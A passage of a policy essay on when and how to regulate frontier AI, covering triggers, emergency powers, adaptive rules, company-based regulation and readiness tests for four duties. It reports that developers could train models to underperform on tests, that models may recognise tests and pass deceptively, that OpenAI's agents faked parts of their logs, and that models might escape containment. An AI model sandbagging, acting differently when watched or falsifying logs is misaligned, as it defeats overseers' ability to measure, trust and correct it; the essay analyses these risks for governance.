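Companies can also change how they develop models to avoid a trigger. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, expected developers to respond to the EU's compute threshold by splitting a model into several products, each trained with compute close to the limit. Splitting a model would do less to avoid a trigger based on ability, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the relevant tasks. A sliding scale gives developers less reason to use such tactics, since a slightly more capable model brings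 only slightly heavier duties. But the regulator must then measure ability accurately along the whole scale instead of around one threshold.

Triggers based on AI's effects have a different problem, because other things can cause the same effects. Unemployment, for example, also rises in an ordinary recession. The cause hardly matters if the trigger releases unemployment benefits, since people out of work need the money either way, but it would matter a great deal if the trigger imposed a new duty on AI developers.

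An automatic trigger is easier to accept when a government applies it to its own use of AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that ministries, courts and other public bodies write "if-then" rules for the AI they use. If a certain ability or pattern of incidents appears, stricter access controls, independent review or suspension would follow automatically. The public bodies would also review their arrangements every three or six months. If a tax office suspends its own chatbot by mistake, it loses some convenience and can switch it back on. Mistakenly suspending a company's product harms somebody else, so a regulator needs the slower procedure with evidence and an appeal.

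### Powers held in reserve

Some events will move too fast for certification. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold more quickly and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. A government needs some power it can use within hours. Because it can't list every situation in advance, that power has to be fairly broad, which also makes it easy to abuse.

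Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government published in August 2026, show the danger. They would let ministers act against risky technology suppliers on national security grounds. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister could order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove equipment already installed. Liz Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, said the powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises".

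The powers are based on those Britain used against the Chinese company Huawei in British 5G networks, but they have fewer safeguards. Ministers could issue an order without first publicly designating the supplier as a risk, and they would not have to send the supplier a copy. They would have to publish a notice of the order, but it would name only the company that received the order. The powers could presumably cover a frontier developer when a hospital bought its model. The developer might then lose customers without learning that an order existed, and it could hardly challenge an order it had not seen.

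A hostile supplier that knew it was about to lose access to a power station might do some damage first. That risk justifies telling the supplier a few weeks late, after engineers have removed its equipment, but not keeping the order from it indefinitely. By September, ministers were also considering powers to limit who could use AI systems that might seriously endanger national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Including the clause on AI developers that Smith criticises, the government was considering several wide powers, and it had still not said what a model would have to do before ministers used any of them.

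The Trump administration's barely explained ban on foreign use of Anthropic's most advanced models suggests this risk is real. The EU's emergency power is narrower, because the Commission can order interim measures only if there is also an apparent breach of the AI Act. This gives a company a specific allegation to contest, but it could leave the Commission powerless against a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule.

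A reserve power could instead have a broad scope but a short duration. A minister might stop any model for 30 days on credible evidence of serious danger, but would have to give the developer reasons within a week and report to the legislature. After 30 days the order would lapse unless the legislature or a court extended it. The minister could respond to an unforeseen emergency but could not use the power to punish a company for long.

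Officials also need a procedure for using the power. In October Narayan said Britain was taking its "first steps" in planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Until that work is done, a minister could have the legal authority to stop a model without knowing which companies were running it.

### Rules written to be revised

Reuel and Undheim would go further than triggers and make the rules as a whole easier to revise. They call this adaptive governance, an idea from environmental policy, where earlier management regimes had failed to cope with uncertainty. In their version, the state sets binding minimum standards for safety and responsibility based on current knowledge, then improves them as evidence arrives. They argue that voluntary codes can serve as trials but are not enough, and that writing a law and leaving it alone for five or ten years works only in fairly mature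 industries where change is slow and predictable.

They criticise the EU's compute threshold on these grounds, but wrongly say that the final law has no provision for revisiting it. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. The criticism applies better to California's SB 53, whose threshold only the legislature can change.

In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser call the choice between acting now and waiting a fallacy, since it assumes that a government has only one chance to regulate AI. They accept that a government acting now may pass ineffective rules with the wrong goals. But they also reject waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which they liken to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, because a decision not to act shapes society too. People can change the rules they make, so revising a rule after learning more is a normal part of regulating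 anything that keeps changing. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to gather evidence throughout the life of a rule and to keep improving how they learn.

This is largely right, and it agrees with the economics of delay, in which acting now can be better than waiting if the legislature is likely enough to repeal an unnecessary rule. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that rules are hard to agree on and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when the evidence turns against them. Their solution works only if the law makes revision likely, for example through a sunset clause. It also helps less with events that nobody can reverse, such as the open release of a dangerous model.

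Some revisions come from politics rather than learning. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser describe the Trump administration's pressure on the EU to loosen the AI Act, and in the US a change of president was enough to end the federal reporting duty. A regulator that had to publish the evidence for each change would find it harder to present a change made under political pressure as a lesson from experience.

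Revisable rules also affect how well companies can plan. Skladany thinks adaptive laws would give more certainty to developers, who would know beforehand how the law would respond to each advance in AI. Reuel and Undheim count regulatory uncertainty among the risks of adaptive governance, along with insufficient oversight and regulatory capture. Both can be right because they have different designs in mind. A developer can plan around a trigger whose wording is fixed, but not around an agency that may rewrite its standards every few months. Frequent rewriting also gives lobbyists more opportunities to influence the rules, and companies usually know more about the models than officials do.

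Fixed wording makes rules predictable, but it also locks in mistakes. A legislature could limit both uncertainty and lasting mistakes by putting in the statute what should rarely change, such as the right to information, the right to appeal and the dates of review. An agency could then update the tests and thresholds after giving notice. Companies would not know every future test, but they would know who could change the tests, when, and how to object.

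### If officials do nothing

The difference between a prepared regulator and one that only waits is clearest when the people in charge do nothing. If they ignored AI for six months, the EU would still require developers to assess their models and report serious incidents. California would still receive safety frameworks and some incident reports, but nobody would test the models. AISI would keep testing whatever British ministers had persuaded developers to share. The US federal government would have only what developers had volunteered, and no deadline would have come due.

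In a prepared system, officials keep receiving information without a minister having to request it, and a missed deadline has consequences. Officials may still decide to wait, sometimes for good reasons, but they have to do so openly and explain why. The EU had to amend its law to postpone its rules on high-risk uses, so critics could see the delay, argue about it and hold somebody responsible. The British government, by contrast, put off its frontier bill for more than two years without needing Parliament's permission.

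## How to judge whether a field is ready for binding rules

British ministers said in 2024 that they would legislate once understanding of AI's risks had "matured", but they gave no way to tell when it had. Researchers have proposed more precise tests, some about the evidence of risk and others about how specific a rule should be and whom it should cover.

### Milestones and moving targets

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wanted strong evidence before any "highly committal" law. They proposed four milestones:

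1. a classification of the ways AI could cause harm
2. research on the marginal risk of each, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines
3. a classification of possible policies
4. a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues call these milestones "unworkably vague". Researchers had arguably reached the first one before anyone proposed it, because a public database that classifies AI risks already existed. The last two describe early steps in making regulation, which a legislature has to start itself rather than wait for.

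The complaint is fair, because the article doesn't say who would decide that the field had reached a milestone, or what would count as falling short. The second milestone is still useful because it requires evidence about each risk separately, so a legislature could act on one danger before the whole field had settled. The blueprint has some merit too, since people who disagree about how likely an event is can still agree on what to do if it happens.

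Writing in July 2025, the day after the Senate struck out the moratorium on state laws, Leicht instead judged readiness by whether the current technical approach would last long enough to build a law around it. He found no reliable way to tell. Companies can use the same chips for many purposes, so nobody could have predicted reasoning models from chip purchases. Effects on jobs or growth are easier to observe but may come too late, since a modest improvement can suddenly make a system far more useful or dangerous. He concluded that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively.

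Frontier AI, like medical software, may never pass this test. Leicht's exceptions, such as reporting duties and outside evaluation, are more helpful because they would also help governments recognise a new technical approach. But he warns that such measures can't settle the largest questions, and that politicians rarely unite behind a small measure to address an enormous danger. That makes campaigning harder, but a small rule can still be the right one to pass first.

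### Principles and rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, ask how specific a duty should be. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a specific rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers know exactly how to obey the limit and the police can easily check it, but 70 may be far too fast in fog. The principle covers fog, but people will argue about what speed is reasonable. For AI, a principle might say that developers must keep their models safe and secure, and a rule might name a test they must run before release.

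Schuett and colleagues would prescribe specific behaviour only where regulators understand the risk and know that the behaviour reduces it. They also consider how much companies need legal certainty and whether companies' interests match the public's. For frontier AI, poor understanding of the risks favours principles, but developers may interpret principles loosely to save money or time, which favours rules.

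One proposal is to combine principles with close supervision, perhaps by officials based permanently in developers' offices. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The regulator would then write more specific rules as good practice emerged. Regulators sometimes move in the other direction. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

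The paper is most useful where it considers nine safety practices separately. Reporting duties can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security duties can be moderately specific, since national security experts know a lot about protecting secrets but less about attacks unique to AI. Duties to test models should stay general, because test results depend heavily on elicitation (using the right tools, prompts and extra training to draw out what a model can do), and a developer's own staff usually know best how to do this.

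American legislators considered both kinds of duty in 2026. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable precautions without listing them. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

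ARI, an American advocacy group, complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That is broadly true of the American state laws, though the EU's AI Act does require developers to reduce systemic risks. A duty of care could fill the gap, but somebody would have to judge what care is adequate, and the Cato Institute considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Until they are better equipped, a duty of care would leave much of the judgement to developers.

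### Regulating the company instead of the model

Whether a duty is broad or specific, the law has to say who owes it. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that "the model" is a poor unit for regulation, because developers update models almost weekly and future models may keep learning while people use them. Ball would regulate the company instead, because it changes much more slowly.

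Ball developed the idea with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Their 2025 paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offers sample wording for a law. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration.

The case for using training compute instead is that it is "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify", as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* put it in 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that have since made it less straightforward. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use count as training? If a large model invents a more efficient design, does a small model built on that design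 inherit the large one's duties? Lawyers could answer all these questions, but those in different states might answer them differently. Companies would also argue about what counts as research spending, but accountants have far more experience in deciding that.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than makers of medicines. US law regulates medicines product by product, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. At an AI developer, a thief might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Rules about a model's properties wouldn't cover these risks. The attack on Hugging Face supports their view, because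 OpenAI's decision to switch off filters and a flaw in its network contributed to it, along with the models' abilities.

Regulating the company also avoids having to decide which updates count as a new model. A developer could report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training, storing or running. It would report sooner if it made a major decision that seriously increased the risk, whatever it called the resulting system.

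A developer that spent $3 billion a year could try to escape the rules by dividing the work among four subsidiaries that spent $750 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that banking and employment law already treats companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious with only five to ten frontier firms in the United States.

They say less about dangerous abilities that spread to developers with smaller budgets, and admit they have no very good answer. A company that builds a capable model as cheaply as DeepSeek built R1 might spend well under $1 billion. But a spending threshold would cover a well-funded newcomer with few customers, which California's revenue threshold mostly exempts. A law could set thresholds for both spending and compute, and cover any company that passed either one.

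Company-based regulation settles who has duties but not how strict the duties are or who enforces them. Under Ball's own plan, which is voluntary, developers could have government-authorised private bodies certify their practices in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Lawfare describes a compulsory alternative, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Either arrangement could recruit experts faster than a government department, but only a capable agency could tell whether those experts had become too close to the companies.

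### Seven questions

The questions below draw on these proposals and the history of earlier rules, but none of these researchers proposed them as a set. They work best when applied to one duty at a time.

1. Is the path to harm specified? Somebody should be able to describe the steps from the model to the injury and say what AI adds to each.
2. Can anyone measure the risk repeatably? Two competent teams testing the same model should get similar results.
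3. Is there a known safeguard to require? If there isn't, a developer may have no way to comply except to stop.
4. Can the law define the regulated party stably? The definition should still cover the right companies after the technology changes.
5. Can the regulator check compliance? It needs a right of access and staff who understand what they find.
6. What does society lose by delay? Missed evidence counts as a loss, and so does a harm that nobody can reverse.
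7. Can officials revise the rule? They can accept more uncertainty at the start if a mistake is easy to correct.

What a legislature needs to know depends on the duty it is considering, so it can't just count the favourable answers. A field may be ready for a reporting duty before the path to harm is clear, since the reports should help to reveal it. A ban on a product requires much firmer answers about measurement. The prospect of serious harm from delay also justifies acting on weaker evidence, and should be weighed against the option value of waiting.

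Attempts to improve one answer can worsen another. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. That definition would fit the risk better than one based on compute, but officials could apply it only if they could measure those capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a law that starts to apply when a developer finds a dangerous property gives the developer a reason not to look. A capability definition therefore works better for adding duties to a company that the law already covers.

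### Four duties compared

The table applies the questions to four duties, using evidence available by early December 2026.

| Question | Reporting incidents | Testing for cyberattack capability | Testing for help with biological weapons | Proving that a model will stay under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | Reports help to establish it | Clear, with real examples | Partly clear; an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill | Known only in outline |
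| Repeatable measurement | Good, if the law lists observable events | Fairly good, though a low score proves little | Limited; realistic studies are slow and small | Poor; a model may recognise the test |
| Known safeguard | Telling officials by a deadline | Sealed tests, early access for defenders | Filters and access limits, which fail if a model is openly released | Monitoring and isolation reduce the risk but prove nothing |
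| Stable regulated party | The company | The company | The company, but cheaper developers matter too | The company |
| Checking compliance | Possible with audits, whistleblowers and victims' reports | Possible with access and skilled staff | Possible, but few people have the expertise | Not possible for the proof itself |
| Loss from delay | Evidence from every unreported incident | Time to repair software before attackers strike | Potentially many lives | Potentially the ability to correct the mistake |
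| Ease of revision | Easy | Easy, if an agency sets the tests | Easy for the tests; nobody can undo an open release | A ban is repealable but very costly while it lasts |
| Ready? | Yes | Yes for a duty to test, no for a fixed pass mark | Yes for a duty to test and protect, no for a detailed method | No |

Incident reporting is the area most ready for binding rules. California defined incidents too narrowly, but a legislature can easily fix that by listing events that engineers can observe. A developer might conceal an incident, so the regulator should also accept reports from victims, such as Hugging Face, and compare them with the developer's.

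Cyberattack testing has improved enough to support a binding duty to test. AISI can measure each new model's hacking ability in the same way, and the break-ins of summer 2026 confirmed that such abilities work outside the laboratory. The break-ins also showed that a hacking test can itself cause harm, so a rule that requires testing should also require a sealed test environment.

However, it would be premature to set a test score that decides whether a model can be released. Finding software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers, so a high score doesn't establish that a release would do more harm than good. A law could instead require developers of high-scoring models to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and let the regulator adjust how long that period lasts.

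Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons is harder, because a model that answers biology questions well may add little to what a determined person could find elsewhere. Researchers can measure what it adds by giving some beginners a model and others only ordinary internet access, then asking both groups to plan or carry out a harmless substitute for the dangerous work. These studies need many people. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 10% to 20%, which would matter a great deal. A study with 40 people in each group would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time at the usual standard of statistical significance. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 200 people in each group, and the developer might replace the model before they finished.

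Testing models one at a time can also miss a danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be alarming alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. This is a good reason to assess everything a company runs and to let testers change their methods without waiting for a new law.

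A legislature should require some tests or protections now, without waiting for better studies. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI raised their assessments of the biological risk from their newest models. Ball estimated that year that a given AI capability becomes roughly ten times cheaper within about twelve months, so an ability that only frontier developers have now could soon be widespread. Filters and limits on access already exist, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. The safeguards inside a model are much weaker after an open release, because users can often remove them with little computing power. A duty to test is therefore more useful before an open release than after it.

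The duty to prove control fails on its most important questions. No reliable proof exists, as AISI told the prime minister, and a pass is weak evidence if the model can recognise the test. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would resist human control. If a controllable model always passes their test, but an uncontrollable one recognises the test and passes nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance that the model is uncontrollable only to about 9%. If the test caught nine out of ten uncontrollable models, a pass would lower the chance to about 1%.

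Schuett and colleagues give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming specific rules. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were being tested and ran more cleanly until the test ended. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending it. Inspectors could therefore get a false result even when the developer is honest.

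If a legislature took the word "prove" literally, no developer could lawfully release a sufficiently capable model, so the duty would amount to a ban. If it accepted something less, such as a persuasive safety case, the regulator would need a way to tell a sound argument from one that is merely well written. A legislature may want a ban, but it should debate the ban openly instead of passing it as a test.

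### When nobody can measure the danger

Control of AI systems is the hardest case for any list of readiness criteria, because measurement is poorest where a mistake could be permanent. A legislature that insisted on good measurement before acting would wait longest to address the most serious danger.

The argument for precaution is that irreversible harm justifies acting before the evidence is complete. In their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against acting on speculative estimates in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), objecting that there is no past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI. But officials can't assume that the risk is negligible without data either, so the objection is a stronger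 argument against relying on falsely precise estimates than against taking precautions.

A better objection is that a rule can't protect people if nobody can check compliance. Lorica raises this problem with proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, asking whether a company would break the ban if a coding agent improved its training software, or if an agent ran experiments and selected the best results. A company and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether the company had obeyed. A power to block models has a similar defect if nobody knows the standard. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't tell how to comply, and outsiders can't tell whether the blocked models were the dangerous ones.

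A simple calculation helps to compare the two positions. Let p be the probability of disaster, H the harm it would do, e the share of that expected harm a rule would prevent, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worth adopting if

p × e × H > C

Suppose the probability of harm, p, is 1%, the size of the harm, H, is 10,000 and the cost of the rule, C, is 20, in arbitrary units. The expected harm is 100, so the rule has to prevent more than a fifth of it. If H were 100,000, that threshold would fall to a fiftieth. A very large harm can therefore justify a weak rule, as advocates of precaution say. But if e, the share of the harm that the rule prevents, is zero, the size of the harm makes no difference. The rule could even increase the expected harm, making e negative, if it falsely reassures the public or if careful developers obey it and fall behind careless ones.

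Few rules are completely uncheckable, since a whistleblower may report a breach. Some companies will also obey a vague law because they want to. Penalties after the event are less useful here because a fine can't repair a permanent loss. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes officials who follow a company's work all the time and can threaten deeper investigation and punishment if they have concerns. Without that threat, they might become "well-informed spectators" to a disaster. Such supervisors could make broad duties more effective, but they couldn't certify that a model was under control.

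Regulators can often require a precaution that inspectors can check, even if they can't measure the danger. In 1976 nobody could say how hazardous gene splicing was, but an inspector could see whether a laboratory had the required containment. An AI inspector could check whether a test system can reach the internet, who has permission to copy a model, and whether a person must approve certain actions. The inspector could also check that the company stores activity logs where its models can't alter them, which is sensible because OpenAI's agents have faked parts of their logs.

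These duties are ready now and would have addressed some of what went wrong in 2026. But a company could follow all of them and still lose control of a model that found a way around them, so officials should describe them to the public as containment, never as proof of safety. Inspectors would have to keep checking whether models had got around the precautions, and the regulator would have to update the requirements whenever one had.

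Once a company publishes a model's weights, regulators have no containment to inspect. But publication is one of the easiest facts in the field to check, so a legislature could enforce a restriction on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Deciding which models to restrict would be much harder, and the restriction would deprive researchers and small companies of tools they might use well. It would also do little about models published abroad. A temporary restriction would at least let the legislature decide later whether to allow publication.
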